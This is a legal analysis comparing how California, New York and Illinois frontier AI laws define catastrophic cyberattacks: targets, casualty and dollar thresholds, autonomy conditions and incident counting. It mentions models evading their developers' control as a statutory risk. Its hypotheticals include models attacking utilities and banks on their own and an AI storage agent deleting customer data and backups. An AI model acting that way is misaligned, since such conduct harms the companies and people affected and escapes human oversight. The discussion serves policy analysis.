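# How US state frontier AI laws define catastrophic cyberattacks

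## What are state frontier AI laws, and what does a definition of catastrophic harm do in them?

State frontier AI laws regulate the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models. Three states have enacted one: California (SB 53, 2025), New York (the RAISE Act, 2025, rewritten in 2026), and Illinois (SB 315, 2026). California's legislature also passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. That bill is still relevant because the later laws share much of its structure and some of its phrases.

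The four concern disasters that kill or injure dozens of people or cause at least half a billion dollars in damage. They have little to do with everyday AI harms, such as a biased hiring tool or a chatbot that gives bad tax advice. So each defines which disasters it covers. The defined term is "critical harm" in SB 1047 and in the RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, and "catastrophic risk" in SB 53, the rewritten RAISE Act and SB 315. The cyber limb of a definition is the part that determines which cyberattacks count.

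### From SB 1047 to SB 315

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, was the author of SB 1047. The bill dates from February 7, 2024, according to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation. The Assembly passed it on August 28 and the Senate on August 29. The enrolled bill, the final text sent to the governor, is the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

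Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. According to eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act*, critics argued that such laws could harm innovation or miss the context in which people use AI, including smaller companies' systems in high-risk settings.

Newsom then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to write a policy framework for regulating such models. It published its final report in June 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing that September, describes SB 53 as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations, and as much narrower than SB 1047. However, FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a bill tracker, dates SB 53's introduction to January 7, 2025 and its first passage through the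 Senate to May 28, so the report can only have influenced the amendments made after it came out. Those amendments were extensive. For instance, they removed a requirement for independent audits and merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk".

The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. The AI developer Anthropic supported it, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, making California the first state with a statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety (Future of Privacy Forum, *California’s SB 53*). It took effect on January 1, 2026 (*California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, a 2025 summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine).

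During the same period, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The Assembly approved it first, and the Senate followed on June 12, 2025, according to the legislative update *As New York legislature adjourns, the RAISE Act awaits Gov. Hochul’s signature*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19 and signed an amending bill, S 8828, on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026).

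The second bill was a chapter amendment. In this New York procedure, the governor signs the original bill in return for changes, and legislative leaders then introduce a separate bill to make them, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025). The second bill, S 8828, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the whole article that the first bill had added to state law and replaced it with one that has a new harm definition and a start date of January 1, 2027.

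Illinois moved fastest, passing its law ten days after the replacement text was filed. On May 19, 2026, Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced everything after the enacting clause of an existing bill (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). The Senate passed the amended bill on May 21, and the General Assembly adopted it on May 29 (Digital Policy Alert, *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Until the end of 2026, SB 53 is the only one of the three laws that imposes duties on developers.

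### Who is covered

All of the texts cover a model if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it, where an operation is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. They differ in what they add to this threshold.

SB 1047 also covered a model only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, meaning it trained the model further, became responsible for a covered model of its own if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. The RAISE Act as passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), kept the $100 million test. It also covered cheaper models made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, if the computing for them cost more than $5 million.

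The three enacted laws, in their current form, use revenue instead of training cost as a threshold. Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". One that had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates, is a "large frontier developer", and most of the duties that concern catastrophic risk apply only to this group. Earlier drafts of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million, but legislators raised it to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. As a result, a start-up that spends $300 million of investors' money on one training run and has almost no sales is a frontier developer with a short list of duties under SB 53, though SB 1047 would have covered it fully.

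The New York act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts accredited colleges in the state that do academic research. SB 53 has no such express limit and may reach companies outside California, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster. All of these texts regulate the company that built the model, and ordinary criminal law applies to a hacker who misuses it.

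### The anatomy of SB 53's definition

Every harm definition in these texts has four parts: a size of harm, a list of ways the harm can come about, a causal link to the model or its developer, and exclusions. SB 53 is a good example because New York and Illinois later enacted nearly the same words. SB 53's text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute.

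The harm threshold is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or damage to or loss of property worth more than $1 billion. The harm must arise "from a single incident".

There are three routes, and the incident has to involve a frontier model doing at least one of these things:

- providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
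- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The second route covers both cyberattacks and autonomous crime. The law's autonomy condition, its wording about human oversight, applies to both. The weapons route has no such condition and explicitly covers help given to a human.

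The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model must materially contribute to the harm, and the risk that it will do so must be "foreseeable and material". The act's list of definitions doesn't explain "foreseeable" or "material", so a developer has to make its own judgement, which a court might later revisit.

The definition excludes three kinds of risk. A risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). It also does not count if it comes from lawful activity of the federal government, or from the model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Under a separate provision, a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as lost property.

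A risk must meet all four parts of the definition to count as catastrophic. Suppose a developer worries that its model could coach someone through making a nerve agent and releasing it in a railway station, badly hurting sixty people. Sixty is above the threshold. The weapons route applies if the coaching is at an expert's level, and the causal link is met if the coaching made a material difference and the developer could foresee it. But if equivalent instructions are already on a public website, the risk from those instructions doesn't count. Nor does the risk count if the likely number of injured is forty and the damage is modest, however good the coaching.

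The two earlier definitions have the same basic structure, but each omits different parts. SB 1047 had routes for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous crime, but none for loss of control. It also had a catch-all for other grave harms "of comparable severity", which no later text kept. It required that a covered model "caused or materially enabled" the harm. The RAISE Act as passed had only two routes, weapons and autonomous crime. Instead of SB 53's exclusions, it had a paragraph under which harm that a human inflicted with the model's help counted against the developer only under strict conditions.

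A "critical harm" is an event, and the duties set how likely it had to be by referring to an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. SB 53 instead puts the likelihood test in its definition of "catastrophic risk", which requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material". A developer that considers a disaster too remote to meet that test can therefore conclude that there is no catastrophic risk and that the duties about catastrophic risk do not apply.

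### What hangs on the definition

In SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act, the definition of critical harm determined what developers would have had to prevent. Both would have required safeguards against critical harm and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. A broader definition would have meant a broader ban, which helps explain why the wording was worth contesting.

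The enacted laws contain no such ban. They mainly require developers to produce documents about catastrophic risk, so the definition of that term determines what the documents must cover. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which the acts define as its protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and what it does about them. The developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments when it deploys a new model, and regularly send a state office summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The laws also prohibit misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models.

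Those duties don't apply to a danger outside the definition. A company may still choose to test for it and write about it, and California's legislators acknowledged in their findings for SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily.

Some duties do not depend on the definition of catastrophic harm. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to a state office. Two of the four kinds of incident depend on whether there was death or bodily injury, not on catastrophic risk.

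By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement doesn't cover the definition of "catastrophic risk". In contrast, the annual reports from the New York and Illinois offices, which start in 2028 and 2029 respectively, must include any recommended updates to the acts as a whole.

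### The five texts side by side

The table shows the wording relevant to cyberattacks. It draws on the California Legislature's enrolled SB 1047, AGORA's copy of SB 53, the two New York texts, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315, as enacted).

| Text | Target of the cyberattack | Casualties | Damage | Autonomy condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
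| SB 1047, as enrolled (2024) | Critical infrastructure | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | None in the cyber limb; "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in the separate crime limb |
| RAISE Act, as passed (June 2025) | None named; no cyber limb, only a crime limb | Death or serious injury of 100 or more people | At least $1 billion | "No meaningful human intervention" |
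| SB 53 (2025) | None named; any cyberattack | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people | More than $1 billion | "No meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| RAISE Act, as amended (2026) | None named; any cyberattack | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people | More than $1 billion | "No meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |
| SB 315 (2026) | None named; any cyberattack | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people | More than $1 billion | "No meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |

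The last three rows are identical. SB 1047 is the outlier because the cyberattack part of its definition covered a narrower range of targets than theirs but a wider range of conduct. It counted a model "providing precise instructions for conducting" an attack on critical infrastructure, even if a human carried out the attack. None of the four later texts contains those words.

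## Which targets count: critical infrastructure or any cyberattack?

SB 1047's cyberattack provision covered only attacks on critical infrastructure, while the enacted laws cover cyberattacks on any target. After SB 1047 but before those laws were enacted, New York's legislature passed a definition that didn't mention cyberattacks.

### SB 1047's target, February to August 2024

The bill covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure from the start. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as Wiener introduced it on February 7, regulated models according to their "hazardous capabilities". One of these was the capability to enable at least $500 million of damage "through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure", in a single incident or several related ones. A model qualified if people could use it to enable harm that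 would be significantly more difficult to cause without it, even if the model didn't carry out the attack itself.

The spring amendments did not change which targets count. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis of the March 20 text, summarises the harm in almost the same words as the February clause, and the California Legislature's text of April 8 repeats that clause exactly. On June 5 the Assembly amended the neighbouring clause, on autonomous crime, to require bodily harm, or theft of or harm to property, but the California Legislature's text of that date keeps the February clause on cyberattacks unchanged.

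Over the summer the drafters dropped hazardous capabilities and instead listed the harms directly under "critical harm". They also added mass casualties as an alternative to the dollar figure. The California Legislature's comparison of the August 22 text with the enrolled bill shows that the cyberattack clause had its final wording by that date.

The final wording required that the harm result from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and that the model conduct, or give precise instructions for, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The second requirement matters when malware spreads. If a model attacks a clothing retailer and the malicious code then spreads to a power company and shuts it down, the damage comes from an attack on critical infrastructure, but the model's own attack was arguably on the retailer.

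### What SB 1047 meant by critical infrastructure

The California Legislature's enrolled bill defines critical infrastructure as "assets, systems, and networks, whether physical or virtual", if disabling or destroying them would have a "debilitating effect" on safety, public health, or physical or economic security "in the state". This definition did not change between February and August.

The phrase "physical or virtual" covers software as well as pumps and substations, so a cloud service or a payment network could qualify. Only one of the four interests needs to be at stake, so a container port could qualify through economic security alone, even if closing it would hurt nobody.

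The test is hypothetical. It depends on what would happen if the system went down, whatever the attackers actually did to it. Hackers who quietly copy a power company's customer records have attacked critical infrastructure even though the lights stayed on. (Such an attack would still have had to meet the harm threshold, which is hard to do by copying records.)

"Debilitating" is the vaguest word in the definition. The bill set no minimum for the number of people affected or the length of an outage. An attack that cut off Los Angeles's water supply would clearly qualify. If it cut off only a mountain village, the villagers would be debilitated, but whether that was enough depends on whether "in the state" means anywhere in California or across California as a whole. The first reading is more literal, though a developer could have argued for the second.

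The words "in the state" also limit the clause geographically. They most naturally refer to where the effects would fall, so a dam in Washington State that supplies California with electricity could qualify. If a model built in San Francisco had given a hacker precise instructions for poisoning the water system of Cleveland, Ohio, the clause would not have applied, and California's attorney general would have had to rely on the bill's catch-all for other grave harms to public safety and security, which had no geographic limit.

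The enrolled bill also used the term in its shutdown rules, which required developers to consider the risk that shutting down a model would disrupt critical infrastructure.

### The federal definition and SB 833

SB 1047's definition closely resembles the federal one in 42 U.S.C. 5195c(e), which Congress enacted in 2001 as part of the USA PATRIOT Act. AGORA's *California SB 833* (2025) contains a third definition, from a later California bill that would require human oversight of AI systems that state agencies use to run critical infrastructure. The bill had not become law when AGORA collected its copy in March 2026.

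| | SB 1047 | 42 U.S.C. 5195c(e) | SB 833 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can qualify | Assets, systems and networks, physical or virtual | Systems and assets, physical or virtual | Systems or assets |
| Whose loss counts | Effects "in the state" | "So vital to the United States" | "So vital to the state" |
| Interests | Physical security, economic security, public health, safety | Security, national economic security, national public health or safety | Public health, safety, economic security |
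| Sectors listed | None | None | Sixteen, as examples |

The main difference between the first two is scale. The water supply of Fresno, a city of about half a million people, would probably meet SB 1047's test, but it would be much harder to call it vital to the United States.

SB 833 lists sixteen infrastructure sectors, and the lack of such a list was SB 1047's most obvious gap. The sectors are those the federal government uses in its own infrastructure planning, including water and wastewater, health care and public health, and information technology. Hospitals therefore belong to a listed sector, but a particular hospital presumably counts only if it is also "so vital to the state" that its loss would be debilitating.

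The SB 833 definition also contains the phrase "but not unintended use", which apparently limits the kinds of impact that count. The bill doesn't explain the phrase. If it excludes harm from misusing a system without disabling it, the definition would leave out some serious attacks, such as one that keeps a water plant running but changes the chemical dose.

The two California bills also regulate parties with different relationships to critical infrastructure. SB 1047 covered attacks on infrastructure that the model's developer might have had no connection with. A company training a general-purpose model would have had to think about every dam, hospital network and bank that someone might use the model to attack. SB 833 puts duties on the state agency that runs the infrastructure, which knows what it operates and can assess what would happen if its system failed.

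### New York's definition without a cyber limb

As passed in June 2025, the RAISE Act had no separate provision for cyberattacks and covered only harm caused through weapons or autonomous crime (AGORA, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, 2025). *New York’s RAISE Act Would Require Security Protocols from Leading AI Developers*, an article from ASIS, an association of security professionals, accordingly lists "automated crime, bioweapons" and other widespread harm as the act's concerns.

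A cyberattack could still count, but only if the model acted with "no meaningful human intervention" and its conduct matched an offence in New York's penal law that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Article 156 of the Penal Law covers computer crime, including computer tampering, which involves gaining unauthorised access to a computer and intentionally altering or destroying someone else's data or programs. An attack that wiped a company's servers would easily fit that offence. One that flooded a website with traffic until it crashed, without altering any data, would fit less well, and the attorney general might have had to find another offence.

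The RAISE Act also left intent unclear. It required conduct that would be a crime "if committed by a human", but it didn't specify the imagined human's state of mind. This matters because a human who deletes a hospital's records is tampering only if the deletion is deliberate. SB 1047's drafters had noticed this problem, and their June 5 text referred to a human "with the necessary mental state", but those words were gone by August. The enrolled SB 1047 and the RAISE Act describe the eligible crimes in nearly identical terms, so New York's drafters seem to have copied SB 1047's provision on crimes but not its provision on cyberattacks.

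Despite this omission, the June 2025 text already covered attacks on any target, because computer tampering is a crime whoever the victim is. An attack counted only if the model acted alone and the harm was large enough.

### SB 53's undefined "cyberattack"

SB 53 restored the word "cyberattack" but moved it to the route for autonomous crime, just before murder, assault, extortion and theft. In AGORA's copy of the statute, that route doesn't mention infrastructure or include an equivalent of "in the state", so an attack on Cleveland's water system could count.

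The statute defines twelve terms, including "affiliate", "deploy" and "property", but not "cyberattack". SB 1047 didn't define it either, though it did define an "advanced persistent threat" as a well-resourced adversary that might try to break into the developer's own systems. However, SB 1047's definition of critical infrastructure helped narrow the clause, so its scope depended less on the meaning of "cyberattack".

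The lack of a definition won't matter for most of the attacks that could reach the harm threshold. Nobody would dispute that disabling a power grid with malware is a cyberattack. But suppose a cloud storage company gives an AI agent full administrator access and asks it to free up space, and the agent deletes the data of thousands of business customers, including the backups, causing billions of dollars in losses. It is less clear whether this is a cyberattack, because the agent had permission to be in the system and may have had no hostile aim.

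A California court would probably begin with the ordinary meaning of "cyberattack", and technical glossaries are evidence of that meaning. The glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, describes a cyber attack as targeting an organisation's use of cyberspace in order to disrupt, disable, destroy or maliciously control its computers, or to corrupt or steal its data. The storage agent destroyed data, but the glossary's reference to purpose makes it doubtful that this was an attack.

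California Penal Code section 502, the state's main computer crime statute, points the other way. It prohibits various acts done knowingly and without permission, including altering, deleting or copying data, disrupting computer services, and introducing viruses or other "computer contaminants". In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), the federal appeals court for the western states held that section 502 can apply to a person who logs in with valid credentials and then misuses the data. By that standard, the storage agent's deletions look much more like an offence, if it makes sense to call a model's actions "knowing".

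But a court wouldn't have to adopt section 502 as the definition. SB 53 refers to crimes only in the second half of the clause, so the legislature may have meant "cyberattack" to be independent of the criminal law. The clause also lists theft and extortion separately, so the law would cover stealing data for money anyway. This could suggest that "cyberattack" mainly adds disruption and destruction. The legislature's findings include "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the sources of catastrophic risk without specifying who is hacked, which gives some support to a broad reading of which targets count.

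Section 502 seems the most useful of these sources as a list of acts because it is specific, it is California law, and courts have experience with it. Its knowledge requirement fits less well because it was written for people. A court in New York or Illinois would look first at its own state's frontier AI law and then at that state's computer crime law, so the same word could have a slightly different meaning in each of the three states.

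### A water utility, a hospital chain and a software repository

To isolate the effect of the target, suppose a frontier model carries out each of the following attacks entirely by itself, and each does enough harm in a single incident to pass every threshold.

The first attack shuts down the pumps of a water utility that serves a million Californians. SB 1047's cyberattack clause was written for this kind of target, a physical system whose loss would be debilitating for public health in the state. Under the RAISE Act as passed, the attack counts if it amounts to a crime such as computer tampering. It probably does, because the model would have to alter the pumps' control software or its data. Under the three enacted laws, the attack qualifies as a cyberattack without any further proof about the target. If the utility were in Ohio, only the result under SB 1047's cyberattack clause would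 change.

The second attack encrypts the records of a hospital chain, and the model demands a ransom. Under SB 1047, whether the target is critical infrastructure depends on the chain. If it runs forty hospitals across California on one records system, that system very likely qualifies, because losing it would stop operations and divert ambulances. If it runs six small hospitals in cities with plenty of others, the argument is weaker, since patients could go elsewhere. The size of the harm would be evidence that the chain mattered, but the bill made the target's status a separate test. The later texts don't include that test. Ransomware involves tampering with data and extortion, so it fits New York's original crime limb, and it fits SB 53's second route as both a cyberattack and extortion.

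The third target is a public software repository, a website from which programmers download packages of code to use in their own programs. The model inserts malicious code into a popular package, and thousands of companies install it with their next update. Under SB 1047's definition, whether the repository is critical infrastructure depends on the effect of incapacitating or destroying it. Many companies keep copies of the packages they need, so an outage of a few days would be annoying but perhaps not debilitating. The definition leaves out the greater danger, which is that the repository keeps working and distributes the malicious code.

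The attorney general could reply that the infected companies include power suppliers and banks, so the model attacked critical infrastructure through the repository. The same argument arises with the retailer whose malware reached a power company, but it is stronger here if the model chose the package because those companies used it. SB 833's list includes information technology, but the repository would still have to be vital to the state. Under SB 53 and its successors, poisoning the package is a cyberattack on any sensible definition. The original RAISE Act would also cover it, since the model altered someone else's program without authorisation.

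### Limiting the conduct instead of the target

Leaving the target out of the definition spares developers and courts arguments like these. It also fits how developers can test models. Finding a flaw in a server and taking control of it requires much the same skill whether the server belongs to a bank or a games company, and developers can't know in advance which one a user, or the model acting on its own, will attack. A list of important targets can go out of date or miss obscure software that many important systems depend on.

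The gain is smaller than it appears, however, because SB 1047 also had a crime limb, which covered serious crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight, whatever the target. In February 2025, hackers took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. That loss would hardly debilitate California, so SB 1047's cyber limb would not have applied to a similar theft by a model. The crime limb would have, if the model had acted largely alone. SB 53 covers the same theft through its second route, with a stricter autonomy condition, but it leaves out SB 1047's separate treatment of infrastructure, under which a model's help to a human attacker could count.

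Naming a target also helps developers decide what to test, an advantage the enacted laws give up. A company that must consider attacks on critical infrastructure has a reason to test its model's knowledge of the industrial controllers that open valves and switch circuits, which differ from office computers. Under SB 53, a company may choose to run such tests, but the word "cyberattack" doesn't direct it to them.

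Naming the target also lets legislators set a lower harm threshold where an attack would be most dangerous. SB 833 would require the staff overseeing an agency's AI systems to assess risks that could lead to more than $500,000 in property damage, far less than the figure in any of the frontier AI laws. That low figure is workable because the bill applies only to infrastructure that state agencies run. A law that covers cyberattacks on any target needs another way to exclude routine hacking. SB 53 uses the size of the harm and the autonomy condition.

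The California legislature's findings for SB 53 don't give a reason for dropping critical infrastructure. Lawmakers were still hearing about the danger after SB 1047's session had ended, when a California State Assembly committee analysis warned that a frontier model "could become autonomous and disrupt critical infrastructure". The structure of SB 53 suggests that its drafters folded cyberattacks into the provision on autonomous crime, which had never named a target, and that the reference to infrastructure disappeared along with the old cyberattack provision. This is an inference from the wording, and it doesn't explain why they merged the two.

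## How many casualties or how much damage must an attack threaten?

All three enacted laws set the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident.

These figures apply to risks, so no attack needs to have happened. A developer has to estimate how much harm its model could foreseeably cause, and the wording around the figures determines which losses the developer counts.

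### How the figures changed

| Text | Deaths or injuries | Damage | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, February 2024 | No casualty test for cyberattacks | At least $500 million | One, or several related ones |
| SB 1047, amendments proposed in June 2024 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | One, or several related ones |
| SB 1047, as enrolled | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | A cyberattack or a series of them |
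| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | No limit stated |
| SB 53, July 8, 2025 | More than 100 people dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | A single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct" |
| SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | A single incident |

SB 1047 originally set only a dollar threshold for cyberattacks. The Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of an early version mentions mass casualties only in connection with weapons. An attack on a water plant that poisoned two hundred people but cost little to clean up would therefore not have qualified. A casualty test for cyberattacks appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis of amendments proposed that June. Staff described the amendments in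 general as clarifying the bill's language and scope, and their summary gives no separate reason for the casualty test.

New York's legislature set numerical thresholds for casualties and damage in June 2025, and SB 53 had nearly the same ones by July. It isn't clear whether one bill's figures came from the other. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the staff analysis for a July 16 hearing, compares the two bills and calls their definitions similar, but doesn't trace the figures. Staff linked SB 53's definition to advice from Newsom's working group, which had told policymakers to focus on risks beyond those of earlier technologies such as search engines. The passage they quoted contains no casualty or dollar figure.

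The reduction from 100 people to 50 resulted from that July hearing. Wiener had agreed to many committee amendments, and staff explained the major ones at length in their analysis, including a revenue threshold for developers and independent audits. The new figure appears only in the marked-up text of the bill, under "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments", even though it halves the casualty threshold. Earlier in the analysis, staff had defended the old figures by arguing that "only the most dire situations" would qualify.

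Staff didn't say who asked for 50. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the later analysis for the September hearing, quotes a letter of support from Anthropic and a joint letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups. In those letters, neither Anthropic nor the trade groups asked for a different harm threshold. Anthropic referred loosely to "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages", and the trade groups objected to the revenue threshold, the penalties and the reporting deadline, among other things. A lower casualty figure makes the definition broader, so the bill's opponents had little reason to propose it. The sponsors, the committee or Wiener's office seem more likely to have done so, but this is a guess based on their interests.

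There is no better explanation for the dollar figure. Staff called SB 53 much narrower than SB 1047 without mentioning that the damage threshold had doubled. New York adopted California's entire definition in 2026, including both figures.

### Deaths and serious injuries

SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths towards its threshold of more than 50 people, so an attack on a chemical plant that put 51 workers in intensive care and killed nobody would be above it. Some summaries of the bill, including two by committee staff, mistakenly mention only deaths. The staff's July synopsis refers to "more than 100 deaths" and their September synopsis to "more than 50 deaths", although both analyses give the full definition soon afterwards.

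*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, Johnson's article for the news site CalMatters, also makes the test sound easier to meet than it is. It describes the threshold as "the death or injury of 50 or more people", but the injuries must be serious and the number of people must be more than 50.

Deaths and serious injuries presumably both count toward the threshold of more than 50 people, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would meet it. The definition refers to a number of people, and it would be strange if an attack that killed 50 and seriously injured another 50 did not qualify. A developer could still argue that the law requires more than 50 deaths or more than 50 serious injuries.

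SB 53 doesn't define "serious injury", and other California laws define similar terms differently. The Penal Code's definition of "serious bodily injury", which applies to battery, includes concussion and broken bones. The Labor Code's definition of a serious workplace injury generally requires a hospital stay for treatment, an amputation, the loss of an eye or serious permanent disfigurement. Suppose a cyberattack turns off a city's traffic lights, and sixty people break a wrist or a collarbone in the resulting car crashes but go home the same day. The Penal Code's definition would cover all sixty injuries, while the Labor Code's might cover none.

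SB 1047's "mass casualties" left even more room for argument. "Casualties" ordinarily includes the injured. Emergency planners use "mass casualty incident" for an event that overwhelms local medical services, and a dozen patients might do that in a remote county. The $500 million alternative suggests the drafters meant something larger, but the bill did not specify a number of casualties.

For attacks that hurt people, the casualty test in the enacted laws is much easier to meet than the $1 billion test. When it weighs the costs and benefits of safety rules, the US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at roughly $13 million and preventing a serious injury at roughly a tenth of that. By those values, 51 deaths come to about $660 million and 51 serious injuries to about $70 million. Attacks that only destroy data or stop businesses from operating can meet only the $1 billion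 test.

### "Damage" or "damage to, or loss of, property"

The enrolled version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required at least $500 million "of damage" but didn't define damage. Fortune (2024) reported the threshold as "property damage above $500 million", which is narrower than the bill's wording.

The rest of the bill gives some reason to read "damage" broadly. Its clause on criminal conduct by a model required that conduct to result in death, great bodily injury, "property damage, or property loss", and separately required mass casualties or $500 million "of damage". The drafters' use of "damage" alone in the second requirement suggests they meant more than property damage. On this reading, a factory's lost sales during a blackout would count towards the $500 million. A developer could answer that "damage" usually means harm to a thing, and that lawyers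 use the plural "damages" for money owed as compensation. The bill was vetoed, so no court had to decide between these readings.

SB 53 settles part of this by requiring "damage to, or loss of, property" and defining property as "tangible or intangible". The July 8 text referred instead to "damage to rights in money or property", which is similar to the wording of the RAISE Act as passed. The committee's July amendments replaced that phrase without explanation. The September analysis gives the new wording in its summary of the bill but repeats the old wording in its commentary, so anyone who relied on the commentary would apply a test no longer in the bill.

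The change probably makes little difference to whether stolen money counts. California's Civil Code defines personal property to include money, and "loss of" property covers theft even when the stolen thing is undamaged.

Destroyed data very likely counts as well, because the word "intangible" makes it hard to argue that wiped records are not property. In *Ward General Insurance Services v. Employers Fire Insurance* (2003), a California appeals court held that a company that had lost its database had not suffered a "direct physical loss" under its insurance policy, but SB 53 doesn't require the loss to be physical. The value of wiped records is harder to establish. It might be the cost of recreating them, which could be close to zero if the owner had good backups.

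Lost business is the most important uncertainty, because it is often the largest cost of a cyberattack. A shop that closes for a week loses sales it expected to make but never owned, so those losses seem to fall outside the definition, though a court could disagree. A right to payment under a signed contract, however, is a kind of property. California law also expressly treats goodwill as property and defines it as the expectation of continued public patronage, so a company whose customers leave permanently after an attack could claim to have lost property.

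SB 53 does not count a fall in share prices toward its damage threshold. Committee staff listed this exclusion among the changes made "to address opposition concerns", making it one of the few changes to the harm test with a stated reason. Equifax, a credit bureau, lost several billion dollars in market value within days of disclosing a data breach in 2017. Without the exclusion, a fall like that could pass the threshold even if the attackers destroyed nothing.

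The exclusion of falling share prices can be read to imply either that lost profits count as "loss of property" or that they don't. The legislature may have excluded share prices expressly because it thought "loss of property" would otherwise cover many purely financial losses, and it did not exclude lost profits. But a share price largely reflects expected profits, so counting lost profits would bring back much of what the legislature excluded. The second reading seems slightly better because it gives the exclusion more effect.

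### One incident or a series of attacks

SB 1047 allowed the attorney general to add up the damage from several attacks. Its early versions covered "multiple related incidents", and the enrolled bill covered a "series of cyberattacks". SB 53's July text allowed much the same through the words "scheme, or course of conduct". By September 5 those words were gone and only "single incident" remained. Staff's list of concessions to opponents includes "narrowing and refining various definitions", which may cover this change, but the list doesn't mention it specifically.

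Suppose a model breaks into 200 regional banks over six months and steals $8 million from each, for a total of $1.6 billion. The July text would have covered the thefts as a course of conduct. Under the enacted law, each theft looks like a separate incident, and $8 million is less than one per cent of the threshold. The removal of the broader wording strengthens that reading, since a court may infer that the legislature removed it on purpose.

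The number of incidents is less obvious when one action harms many victims. If a model releases a self-spreading program once and it wipes computers at 5,000 companies, that is arguably a single incident with 5,000 victims. Courts have handled a similar problem in insurance, where a policy's limits often depend on the number of "occurrences". In *Chemstar v. Liberty Mutual* (1994), the federal appeals court for the western states, applying California law, treated damaged plaster in 28 homes as one occurrence because all the damage came from one manufacturer's failure to warn. A court that also counted by cause would probably treat the program's release as one incident.

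Deciding whether attacks count as a single incident is harder when many copies of a model carry them out. A thousand copies might attack a thousand companies in one night because one program coordinates them, or because a thousand users happened to ask for similar things. The first case is much more like a single incident than the second. SB 53 gives no test for cases in between, such as copies that act separately but share a list of stolen passwords.

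### Inflation and review

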